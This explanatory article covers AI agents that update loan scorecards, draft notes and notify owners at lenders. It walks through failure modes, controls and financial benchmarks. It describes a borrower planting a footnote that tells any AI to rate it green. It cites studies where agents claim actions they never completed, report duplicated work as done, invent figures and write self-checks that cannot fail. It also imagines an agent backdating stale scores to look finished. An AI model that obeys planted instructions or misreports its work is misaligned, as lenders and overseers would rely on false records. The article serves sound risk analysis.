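# AI agents that update scorecards, draft notes and notify owners in finance, and the controls they need

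## What these agents do, and how they differ from tools that summarise

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program that reads and produces text) to work towards a goal, choosing its own steps and acting through other software. Banks, insurers, asset managers and company finance departments are using agents for internal routines such as collecting figures, updating internal ratings, drafting notes and messaging the staff responsible. Many of these agents never move money, but they do change a firm's own records. The more familiar summarising tools only read material and return text to a person.

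A hypothetical lender has 400 business borrowers. Each month its agent reads every borrower's latest accounts, computes a few ratios and updates the borrower's scorecard, an internal record that uses fixed measures to rate the borrower green, amber or red. The agent then drafts a short note on the result and messages the owner, the lender's named employee responsible for that borrower. In other firms, scorecards may rate suppliers, accounts or business units.

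The ratio to watch is debt service cover, which is the cash a borrower generates in a year divided by the interest and repayments due that year. At 1.00, the cash just covers those payments. Lenders want some slack, so the loan contract in this example requires at least 1.25. The scorecard marks a borrower green at 1.25 or more, amber from 1.00 to just under 1.25, and red below 1.00.

### One borrower, seven tool calls

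A tool call is one request from an agent to other software to read data, write data or send a message. The agent makes seven tool calls for one of the 400, a furniture maker whose score was green last month.

| Call | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the loan terms in the loan database | Minimum cover 1.25; debt service 1,050 thousand for the year (900 of repayments, 150 of interest); the owner's name |
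| 2 | Open the borrower's latest accounts | Cash flow of 1,260 thousand for the same year |
| 3 | Divide, using a calculator | 1,260 / 1,050 = 1.20 |
| 4 | Read the current scorecard | Green |
| 5 | Write the new score | Amber replaces green |
| 6 | Save a draft note in the credit file | Cover of 1.20 against a required 1.25; cash flow 52.5 thousand short |
| 7 | Message the owner | The owner learns of the change and gets a link to the note |

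Only calls 5 to 7 change anything, and other people see or rely on what they change. Over the whole book, the agent makes 2,800 calls a month, of which 1,200 write or send something. Nobody at the lender will follow these calls as the agent makes them. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates financial authorities internationally, likewise notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can go wrong at any of them.

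Call 5 updates the scorecard database, which is the lender's system of record for ratings, meaning the version the firm treats as authoritative. Once the call goes through, the furniture maker is amber for every purpose inside the lender, and there is no more authoritative copy to check the rating against. The lender can keep an audit trail, a protected record of what the agent read, decided, changed and sent, and who approved it. A colleague who doubts the amber rating three months later can then trace the 1,260 back to the page it came from instead of redoing the work.

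### Model, tools, loop and memory

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a database. Ordinary software around the model does that, and the two work in turns.

The software first sends the model a text containing the goal, the lender's rules for scoring, and a list of the available tools with the inputs each one needs. The model replies in an agreed format, naming one tool and filling in its inputs, such as the loan database and the furniture maker's customer number. The software carries out that request, adds the result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model, which makes the next request. This loop ends when the model returns a closing message instead of a request, or when the software reaches a limit on rounds, time or cost.

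An agent's memory is mostly that growing text. The model can use the figure 1.20 when it produces call 5 only because the software has added the result of call 3 to the text. The text cannot grow for ever, so an agent working through 400 borrowers will normally start a new one for each. Some agents also have a longer memory, because the software saves notes in a file or database and puts them back into the text the next month. This is useful for facts such as the furniture maker's financial year ending in September, but a wrong note also comes back every month. The Financial Stability Board lists a deliberate form of this problem, in which an attacker plants false data in an agent's knowledge base, among the risks specific to agents.

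Because the model picks each step after seeing the last result, nobody can write out the full sequence beforehand. If the accounts are missing at call 2, the agent might search another folder, fall back on last quarter's figures, ask the owner, or skip the borrower. A language model also generates its output by probability, so the same missing file could lead to different choices on different days. The Financial Stability Board draft gives the example of a firm that gives an agent a short, well-defined list of operational tasks and pairs it with a language model. Even this agent may repeat tasks, do them in the wrong order or try to go beyond its assigned range.

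The loop is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a document or message as an instruction when it should treat it as data. This can happen because the model receives the lender's instructions and the borrower's accounts as one run of text, and nothing in the text itself reliably separates the two. The borrower supplies the accounts and has an obvious interest in the result, so it could add a footnote instructing any AI system to rate the company green.

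The lender controls the software between the model and the databases. The model can only output a request, which this software then carries out or blocks. Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For the scorecard agent, that would be permission to read the loan terms and accounts of these 400 borrowers, write to their scorecards and credit files, and message the lender's own staff.

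### Agents, summarising tools and scripts

Regulators' definitions of an agent emphasise different things. *GenAI*, a chapter in the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, describes programs that complete tasks for a user autonomously, and that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". That wording distinguishes agents from conventional automation. The glossary in the Financial Stability Board draft describes systems that carry out complex and extended tasks, "often making decisions and taking actions with limited human oversight", which sets them apart from tools that a person operates step by step.

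Neither quite fits the scorecard agent, because its thresholds are predefined and only the steps it takes to reach them are left open. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior executive at the same US body, describes a closer match, which he calls process automation and optimization agents. These analyse data, make decisions "within defined parameters" and coordinate actions across several systems.

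A fixed script, a program whose steps a programmer wrote in advance, could do much of the furniture maker's review. It could fetch two numbers, divide them, compare the result with 1.25 and write amber, the same way every month. It would struggle with 400 sets of accounts in different layouts, where one borrower reports "cash generated from operations", another reports "operating cash flow" and a third sends a scan. The script might then stop or, worse, read the wrong cell. The agent is useful at call 2, where it handles these differences, and at call 6, where it writes the note. If every borrower filed clean figures in one format, the script would be better for the score.

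FINRA found that summarising text and extracting information from it is the most common use of generative AI among its member firms. Given the furniture maker's accounts, a summarising tool would report cash flow of 1,260 thousand and cover of 1.20, below the required 1.25. An analyst would read the summary, open the scorecard and enter the amber rating herself. The same model may well run inside both products, but the agent also has the loop and permission to write to records.

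| | Fixed script | Summarising tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the next step | Code from a programmer | The person using it | The model, after each result |
| What it can change | The fields that the code names | Nothing | Whatever its tools reach |
| Accounts in an unfamiliar layout | Stops or reads the wrong cell | Usually copes, may misread | Usually copes, may misread or improvise |
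| Same input twice | Same steps, same result | Text may vary | Text and steps may vary |
| Where an error ends up | In the record, in the same way every time | In text that waits for a reader | In the record, in ways that vary |

The last row matters most. Suppose the model misreads 1,260 as 1,360, so cover comes out at about 1.30 and the furniture maker looks fine. A summarising tool puts the mistake in a paragraph, where it has no effect until someone reads it. The analyst may notice that the figure does not match the accounts. She may also miss it, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects readers of summaries too. But she at least has a chance to stop the error. The agent leaves the score green, writes a reassuring note and sends the owner a message confirming that all is well. The wrong entry looks the same as the correct ones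 around it, so someone has to suspect it before they can correct it, and then find out who has used it since.

Scripts also write errors into records, as the table shows, but a script repeats its errors. A programmer who finds one misread cell can search for all the others like it and fix them with one edit, whereas an agent may misread a cell for the furniture maker and read it correctly for the next borrower with the same layout.

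The Financial Stability Board draft describes a medium-sized regional bank that built an assistant to extract data from the documents of small and medium-sized businesses and write a credit narrative for the bank's approvers. The assistant extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, the approvers rated more than 70% of its text as useful reference material, and a preliminary proposal took 15 minutes instead of more than a day. That is a reasonable trade-off for a tool whose output goes to a credit approver. The accuracy figure can't be applied directly to a scorecard agent, because it could count single numbers or whole documents. If it counts single numbers, a scorecard agent with accuracy just above 80% could use a wrong cash flow figure for almost 80 of its 400 borrowers, and some of those errors would change a colour on the scorecard.

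In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. In June, the Board had suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase the final guidance dropped. The warning seems right. If asked to make sure that every borrower has a current score, a junior analyst will mention the three whose accounts never arrived, whereas an agent could copy last month's scores forward, put today's date on them and finish. Ruppert attributes part of this difference to tacit knowledge, which human employees have and agents lack.

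The final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), also says that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If a lender tests its agent in March and gives it access to the email system in June, the agent is in effect untested until the lender tests it again.

### How much the agent does alone

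Ruppert defines agents as completing tasks "without human intervention" but also says they operate with varying degrees of autonomy and oversight. These statements contradict each other unless autonomy is defined for each action rather than for the whole system. Four degrees are enough for most finance work: the agent suggests, drafts, acts after approval, or acts and reports.

An agent that suggests actions leaves a person to carry them out. *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes agents that monitor cross-border accounts for mismatched balances and propose remedies before the month ends. An agent that drafts goes further by producing the finished item for a person to check and issue. A large insurer in the Financial Stability Board draft uses an AI system this way to handle about 4,000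 requests a month for quick underwriting quotes. The system reads each incoming email and drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, and underwriters review it.

An agent that acts only after approval needs an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until an authorised person accepts it. The Financial Stability Board reports on a large international bank whose agent runs continuously, looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for blocking them. The bank's fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect, but nobody approves what the agent reads or which patterns it pursues. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank partly credits it for a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses.

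An agent that acts and reports takes the action first and tells people afterwards. The usual safeguard is a human on the loop, who monitors the agent's actions and can stop them but does not approve each one. (A human *in* the loop approves every decision.) The mildest form is the ICAEW example of an agent that alerts the finance team when a regular invoice has not arrived by the 28th. The scorecard agent has the same degree of autonomy but does more, because it changes green to amber in the record before telling the owner.

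The invented lender mixes degrees of autonomy in one workflow. The agent sets the score and sends the message alone, but the note remains a draft until the owner signs it. The lender could, for instance, let the agent set green and amber scores alone but require approval for red, and allow it only to suggest a letter to the borrower. According to CNA, the international standard setter's final guidance similarly calls for risk-based triggers that decide when an agent must seek approval. The current workflow is also hard to reconcile with segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may both prepare and approve the same action, because the agent computes the ratio and then puts its own result into force.

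The labels "in the loop" and "draft" can hide what an agent does without review. The ICAEW article recommends agents with assigned humans in the loop, and quotes the head of Nearform, a consultancy that sells such systems, on matching invoices. His agent compares thousands of invoices with orders and receipts, isolates the mismatches and drafts a query to the supplier, so that the accountant clears exceptions "instead of trawling line by line". She is in the loop for those exceptions, but at best on the loop for invoices the agent has matched wrongly, because they aren't flagged as exceptions and never reach her. Similarly, a draft note is already informing people if colleagues can open the furniture maker's credit file and read it before it is signed.

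### Why a score matters when no money moves

People and systems elsewhere in the lender act on the colour recorded in an internal database, so a wrong colour can cause harm even though no customer sees it and no payment leaves the bank.

Lending is the clearest example. If the furniture maker asks for a larger overdraft next week, the person deciding will look at the scorecard, and an amber rating may lead to a refusal or a higher price. Cover below the contractual minimum can also entitle the lender to renegotiate terms or, under many contracts, to demand early repayment. A wrong rating can lead the lender to deny or withdraw credit from a sound business, or to lend more to one that is running short of money.

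The score can also affect provisions, the amounts a lender sets aside for expected losses. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, the provision for an ordinary loan covers losses expected from default over the next twelve months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the loan began, the provision must cover the loan's whole remaining life. Suppose the furniture maker still owes 3,600 thousand and repays 900 thousand a year, and the lender expects to lose 0.8% of the outstanding balance each year. The twelve-month provision is about 29 thousand. The provision for the remaining four years, with balances of 3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900 thousand, is 72 thousand, ignoring discounting and assuming a constant annual loss rate. If the lender's policy treats a fall from green to amber as a significant rise in risk, an agent that makes this change with a single tool call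 increases the provision to two and a half times its previous size.

Scorecards also decide which borrowers get attention, because a few owners share 400 borrowers and call only those rated amber or red. A borrower wrongly rated green gets no call, and that may be the most harmful error, since early contact is much of the point of monitoring. The Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank whose machine-learning models, which are not agents, raise alerts when a small business's cash flow starts to weaken. In 2022 the models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying, and the bank used the time to discuss new repayment schedules. More than 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default. That figure doesn't show how much the bank's help achieved, because some borrowers would have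 recovered without it and the account offers no comparison group. Like a scorecard update, an alert moves no money, but the bank changed loans because of these alerts.

In one of the Financial Stability Board's worked examples, a firm new to agents bars them from all financial transactions until it has tested them further. That ban would not stop the scorecard agent from setting 400 ratings a month, because setting a rating is not a financial transaction.

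## How an error spreads once an agent can write and send

Suppose the furniture maker's new accounts arrive a day late. At call 2 the agent finds no new file and opens last quarter's, which shows cash flow of 1,365 thousand for an earlier twelve months. It divides that by the same 1,050 thousand and gets cover of 1.30. The true figure is now 1.20, below the 1.25 in the contract, but the agent leaves the score green, saves a note about comfortable cover and sends the owner the usual monthly message that nothing has changed. Nobody at the lender learns that the borrower has broken its loan terms, and lending decisions, provisions and the owner's calls are all based on the wrong score.

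This failure is silent, meaning it produces no error message. Every call worked, the division is right, and the score, note and message agree. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board asks firms to keep the data they use for AI accurate, complete, reliable and secure. Last quarter's accounts may well meet all four requirements, but they are still the wrong accounts for this month's score.

Most of the ways this workflow can fail are old problems in data processing, with ordinary software remedies. (Prompt injection, where somebody causes the error on purpose, needs other defences.)

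| Stage | What goes wrong | Ordinary remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Accounts from the wrong period | Date check against the period due |
| Reading | Wrong currency or scale | Unit check before any calculation |
| Reading | Another company's accounts | Identity check on the registration number |
| Calculating | A figure that appears in no document | A source link for each number |
| Calculating | Cash flow on the wrong definition | A formula in code for each contract |
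| Writing | A retry that writes or sends twice | Idempotency key |
| Writing | Two processes overwriting each other | Version check |
| Sending | A new score but no message | End-of-run reconciliation |
| Next month | The agent's own note used as evidence | A mark on machine-written text, and a rule that uses it |

### Old accounts, wrong units, wrong company

A date check would have stopped the error in the furniture maker's case. The lender knows which period each borrower should be reporting on, so a few lines of code can compare that with the dates on the accounts and refuse the file if they differ. The check also has to cover the length of the period. Dividing nine months of cash flow, say 945 thousand, by twelve months of debt service gives cover of 0.90 and a false red.

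Large unit errors are easy to catch. If the accounts are in single pounds and the agent treats them as thousands, cover comes out at 1,200, and any limit on plausible values will reject it. But a euro figure in a sterling calculation may be off by only 15% or so, which looks like an ordinary change in business. The unit check therefore needs the currency and scale stored with every amount, so that the calculation can reject amounts that don't match.

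Company names are an unreliable way to identify accounts. The furniture maker's parent company might send its own accounts in the same email, under nearly the same name and with five times the cash flow. An identity check compares the registration number on the accounts with the one in the loan database.

A search that appears to have worked can also return the wrong company. Agents reach many databases through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven answered at least one such request as if it were valid. Most often the API ignored a filter whose name it did not recognise and counted everything, which in the worst case inflated the answer 691-fold. A scorecard agent that misnames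 the customer number field could likewise get accounts from the whole loan book and use the first set on the list. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in database queries that run without errors but group records by the wrong key or leave out a filter.

The reply doesn't show that the filter failed, so the software has to send further requests to find out. In one test, Dip and colleagues check that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total. If the lender's database ignores a filter for amber borrowers, it returns all 400 records for amber and all 400 again for everything else, which makes 800 instead of 400.

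How the system responds to a failed check matters even more. In tests on seven openly available models, agents without protection gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of runs with a hidden fault. A warning that the result had failed a check only reduced this to 70.1%, and many agents mentioned the warning but reported the number anyway. Combining the warning with permission to answer "cannot be determined" lowered the rate to 18.2%, although one model was still wrong 59% of the time. When the surrounding software withheld the suspect number, 1.7% of answers were wrong.

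That last figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because it covers the faults that the check targets. On nine real APIs, with one filter name changed in the documentation, the share of wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. The software mostly avoided errors by leaving questions unanswered, and seldom led the agent to the right number.

A lender should put its date, unit and identity checks in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, where they can block a figure. Telling the agent to "check the date carefully" is no substitute. The scorecard also needs a fourth value, "not scored", alongside green, amber and red. Without it, an agent that has no usable accounts must either pick a colour or leave last month's in place, and readers will take last month's colour for this month's.

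### Invented figures and wrong definitions

An agent that finds no figure may make one up. *When the Database Fails* (2026) tested six language models as booking assistants whose databases returned nothing, returned results from the wrong domain or broke down. Better-structured instructions reduced invented answers, but the rate still ranged from 6% to 37%, depending on the model. Booking a hotel differs greatly from reading accounts, but in both tasks the model may not find a fact it needs.

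A source link records the file, page and line from which the agent took a number. Code can then check that the number appears there, and an invented number will normally fail that check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original fault. That fault was fabrication in 26% of the runs and a wrong decision made with adequate information in 42%. Tracking the source of stored facts was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control. A language model made these judgments when it annotated the runs, and nobody reran the agents with the control in place.

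A source link can't show that the agent chose the right page, though. In the furniture maker's case, the 1,365 thousand would link correctly to a page of real accounts. The link would make the mistake quick to find, but only once someone looked.

Loan contracts also differ in how they define cash flow. Suppose the furniture maker's contract counts it after tax, which gives the 1,260 thousand, while a more prominent line in the accounts shows 1,400 thousand before tax. Using the larger number gives cover of 1.33 and a green score. The remedy is to have someone who has read the contract write its formula once, in code. The agent then supplies the inputs by name, and the code does the calculation the same way every month. A colleague can inspect the formula much more easily than a calculation the model improvised. The agent can still put the wrong number in the "tax paid" field, so both the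 formula and the source links are needed.

Agents often have evidence of these errors before they write anything, but they rarely act on it. An agent that uses last quarter's accounts by mistake, for example, has the date on the front to check. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The faults began early, typically less than a fifth of the way through. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent usually changed its next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind it.

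### Writing twice, overwriting and failing to send

Until call 5, the lender can discard a bad run without having to undo anything. From then on, even a correct write can go wrong in transit. If the connection times out, the agent cannot tell whether the request never reached the database or the database made the change and the reply was lost. Retrying may make the change twice. Repeating a request to set the score to amber does no harm, because the score stays amber. Engineers call such a request idempotent. But if a request to lower the score by one level runs twice, a green borrower drops to red instead of amber. Retries can also duplicate notes and messages, and two copies of one note may look like two reviews that reached the same conclusion.

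An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The receiving service carries out a request with a given label only once and answers any repeat with the original result. Without a key, an agent can check whether its first attempt worked before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. When only the reply had gone missing, the stronger models checked and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. But in 56% of runs where the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the agent sent another request and both took effect.

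Offering keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried, for instance by adding "-retry1". It is safer for ordinary software to build the key from the customer number, the month and the action, and to create a new key only for a deliberate correction. The lender also can't rely on the agent to disclose duplicates, since agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

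Two processes can also overwrite each other's changes. Suppose the agent reads the furniture maker's score, which is green, at 10:00. At 10:02 an analyst hears that the company has lost its biggest customer and changes the score to red. At 10:03 the agent finishes its calculation and writes amber, replacing the analyst's red. Database engineers call this a lost update. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Agents make lost updates more likely because a model may take seconds or minutes between reading a record and changing it. A system can lock the record for that long, but doing so blocks every other agent that needs the same data (*CoAgent*, 2026).

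A version check leaves the record open for others to edit. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a typical design, in which each file has a version number that goes up with every change, and each write must include the number the agent read. If the agent reads the furniture maker's scorecard at version 17 and the analyst then changes it, the scorecard moves to version 18. The database rejects the agent's write for version 17 and returns the current content, so the agent can start again.

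The version number should come from the software that did the reading. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting small language models state the number. The models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of cases, compared with none when the software kept the number.

Version checks also block harmless writes, because a new phone number in the record raises the version number just as a new score does. In a scripted test, the check blocked 80% of the writes that followed changes irrelevant to their safety. A narrower check that covered only the facts relevant to the write blocked none of these, but it missed all five hazards outside its list of conditions. After a false block, the scorecard agent has to do little more than read the record again, so the plain version check seems the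 better default. But it doesn't stop the agent from overwriting the red score on its second attempt, when it reads red at version 18, calculates 1.20 again and writes amber with the right version number. The lender also needs a separate rule that the agent may not replace a score set by a person.

The last step, notifying owners, may not happen at all. If the email system is down for ten minutes, thirty borrowers may get new scores and notes while their owners get no message. The agent's closing report is weak evidence that the messages were sent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that in simulated customer service, agents claimed to have completed an action that had not taken place in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Having another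 language model read the transcript helped little. The best model scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

End-of-run reconciliation is a script that compares the records themselves. For each of the 400 borrowers, it checks for one current score or "not scored", one note with a matching ratio, and one message delivered to the present owner. Anything missing or duplicated goes to a person. The script should compare content as well as count items, because an agent can update a record correctly and then report it wrongly. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found this error in 77% of failed runs on chains of 20 dependent tasks, after excluding task groups containing tasks that no model could pass. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the nine simulated settings, so the percentage is weak evidence about other workflows.

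The furniture maker's run on old accounts would pass this reconciliation, since all three records agree on 1.30. Checks catch the errors that their writers anticipated. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of eight weeks of silent failures in one live agent system, reports that thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks blocked 87% of incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new kinds of incident. A person reading the output was the best detector of new kinds.

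### When the agent reads its own notes

A month later the agent opens the credit file and finds its own note that cover is a comfortable 1.30. If the new accounts are a poor scan, that note may be the clearest statement about the borrower in the file. The agent relies on it and writes a second reassuring note, so both are in the file when it returns the following month.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an old error influencing what an agent does and that error ending up in a new record. The new record is the greater concern for the lender, because correcting the original note leaves the copies in place. Filtering the file for recent and relevant material doesn't help much, because, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) argues, a false fact can be just as recent and relevant as the true one.

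The damage a wrong value does depends heavily on what else the agent can see. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory, which raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, but only 10 when it did. The model should therefore be given the original accounts whenever it computes a score. This does not guarantee a correct score, since *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives examples in which an outdated memory still affects the answer after the agent has recognised the newer information.

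In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which a model repeatedly answered from a set of records and added its answers to them. Source marks, which are usually recommended for machine-written text, made no difference unless they correlated with the truth. This makes sense because a label on every machine-written note doesn't help the model tell the correct notes from the incorrect ones.

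Marking machine-written notes is still useful if the software acts on the mark. The lender can exclude marked notes from the scoring inputs but leave them available to people. The mark should also stay on the note after the owner signs it. Otherwise, a note that nobody checked closely will look like a human assessment the following month. Requiring new notes to agree with older ones would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues tried a similar rule that admitted only answers matching the majority of records, and it made matters worse when most of those records were false.

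Their simulations also suggest that checking records early helps more than checking them late. When runs started with nine false records out of ten, 47% still had mostly false records after 150 rounds. Adding 15 true records early cut this to 20%, while adding the same 15 late only cut it to 40%. The records never expired and the setting was artificial, so a lender can't expect the same percentages. But early additions worked better for all five models, which favours checking a new agent's notes closely in its first months over a large clean-up at the end of the year.

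### How small errors add up

All the rates for the lender in this part and the next are illustrative. If each of the six calls other than call 3, the calculator, goes right 99% of the time, the chance that all six go right is 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Across 400 borrowers, about 23 would have an error in the score, note or message each month. At 99.9% per call, two or three would.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step, or for one borrower, doesn't change the chance of another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from a similar assumption but finds that it doesn't hold for real models, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct themselves.

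Errors affect fewer records when they cluster on the same borrowers. A bad scan might cause errors at several steps, but it spoils only one borrower's record. With six calls at 99% accuracy each, the lender can expect 24 step errors a month. Those errors would spoil 24 records if each fell on a different borrower, but only four if all six calls always failed together.

Wan and colleagues at the API company Postman compared real runs with the success rate expected if tasks failed independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks, which predicts success on about 35% of chains of 20 tasks, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not require every intermediate task to be right. The rest is probably because a model that copes with the early tasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones too.

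Errors are more dangerous when many borrowers share the cause. If 100 borrowers use the same accounting package and an update moves the cash flow line, the agent may misread cash flow for all 100 in one night. The long-run average can stay at 23 wrong records a month while the monthly count varies widely. In the most extreme case, all 400 records are wrong in one month out of 17 and none are wrong in the other 16.

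Spot checks are less reliable when errors arrive together. If errors are independent, a reviewer who checks 20 random records will find at least one bad one in about 70% of months. In the extreme case, where all the errors fall in one month out of 17, the same reviewer finds nothing in the other 16 and may have stopped looking by the time the bad month comes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption, and describes runs that tend to either go well or go badly off course. A lender can guard against the bad month by checking each batch as a whole before releasing it. If 12 scores change on a normal night and 90 change tonight, the software should hold all the writes until someone finds out why.

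### How many warnings are right

The owners see the results as messages, only some of which are about a fall in a score. Suppose that 20 of the 400 borrowers have really deteriorated this month. The agent catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 380.

| | Warning sent | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not deteriorated | 19 | 361 | 380 |
| Total | 37 | 363 | 400 |

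So the agent sends 37 warnings, and 18 of them, just under half, are right. The share is this low for an agent that sounds 90% or 95% accurate because healthy borrowers outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to one. In a calmer month with only five deteriorating borrowers, fewer than one warning in five would be right.

If the agent found all 20 bad cases, the share of correct warnings would rise only from 49% to 51%, whereas cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. The lender should therefore focus on rechecking the flagged cases, which is practical with only 37 of them. It could repeat the date, unit and identity checks with a separate program, or have someone open the source link before the message goes out.

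Detectors that have been tested can be much less precise than the one in this example. When Dip and colleagues gave a language model the results of their consistency checks, the model flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of sound ones. That was a different task, but at the same rates the lender's book would produce about 69 warnings, of which 16 or 17 would be right. An owner who gets three false alarms for every real one has good reason to stop reading them.

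The two missed borrowers are harder to find because neither has a warning. A random sample of 50 from the 363 borrowers without warnings would include at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. Checking borrowers whose reported cover is just above 1.25 first is probably a better use of time, and that group includes the furniture maker with its false 1.30.

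## Controlled tests of agents on financial tasks

The lender's error rates so far were illustrative. Researchers measure real error rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. None of the benchmarks below tests the whole job of re-rating a loan book and messaging its owners, but together they cover most of the steps. Their creators tend to choose hard tasks because easy ones don't separate good models from bad, so a score of 25% doesn't necessarily mean that an agent would get three in four borrowers wrong.

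### Reading and answering

Calls 1 to 3 of the furniture maker's review only read data and calculate. The closest test of those steps is *Finance Agent v2*, a set of 927 questions about public companies from Vals AI, a firm that evaluates AI models. A bank might ask a junior analyst the same kind of question, such as how long one retailer holds its inventory compared with another. The agent can search company filings and the web, query the documents it finds and use a calculator, but the test includes no records for it to change.

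Each question has a list of checks. Some are dealbreakers, which are facts or figures that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that misses a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer earns credit for the checks it meets. Three language models grade the answers, and Vals AI averages each tested model's results over three runs on 450 private questions.

In June 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%. No model reached 46% when an answer had to meet every check. By mid-October the top score had risen to 65.4%, also from a Google model, according to LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*, a page that tracks the results. In June, the best models scored over 70% on general quantitative questions, which include ratios like debt service cover, but no more than 23% on financial modelling, where each result feeds the next.

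In one published error, the model was asked whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay policyholders a rebate. US insurers owe one if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care. The model answered that Centene had paid rebates under some plans but would have owed none as a single company. It lost marks because the expected answer was that Centene owed no rebate. A human reader might side with the model, which cited $87.5 million of rebates in Missouri. The disagreement is about whether to measure the group or its parts. Loan contracts raise the same question when a borrower like the furniture maker has a parent company.

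Vals AI has also tested how well models understand long credit agreements, the kind of document that sets the lender's minimum cover of 1.25. Claude Opus 5 had the top score on this test, *CorpFin*, in August 2026, with 73.19%. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because it considers the scores saturated, although the best model still missed more than a quarter of the marks. The scorecard agent does not need to interpret credit agreements because it reads the minimum from the loan database.

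Scores from different years are hard to compare because the tests change as well as the models. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) introduced the first version, with 537 questions, and The Decoder reported a score of 48.3% for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. Vals AI then wrote harder questions and tightened the grading, so the lower scores in June don't mean the models got worse.

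### Editing spreadsheets and files

Building a spreadsheet leaves more room for error than answering a question, because the agent has to design the calculation as well as find the inputs. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 agents on building 101 financial spreadsheets from instructions and raw inputs. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. To pass, an agent had to get every final figure right and break no more than a few of 128 other criteria, such as stating units and right-aligning numbers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks.

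A lender cares more about the figures than the alignment. When graded only on the final figures, the best agent was right on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hard ones.

In 44% of the attempts with wrong figures, the agent had misread the instructions. One agent, for example, paid a full monthly salary twice a month. On one task, seven agents reported the share capital balance (933.6 million) instead of the requested cash movement (26.4 million). Another 28% of the failures came from poor professional judgment, such as comparing a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it. Only 11% were plain construction errors, such as entering a payment as a receipt. Among the strongest agents, misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of failures. With better models, a larger share of the remaining errors is therefore the kind that a source link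 can't reveal.

The agents often added checks to their workbooks, but many could hardly fail. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast at the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. In dozens of workbooks, the main error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. A date check that the scorecard agent wrote for itself could have the same weakness, so someone else should write it.

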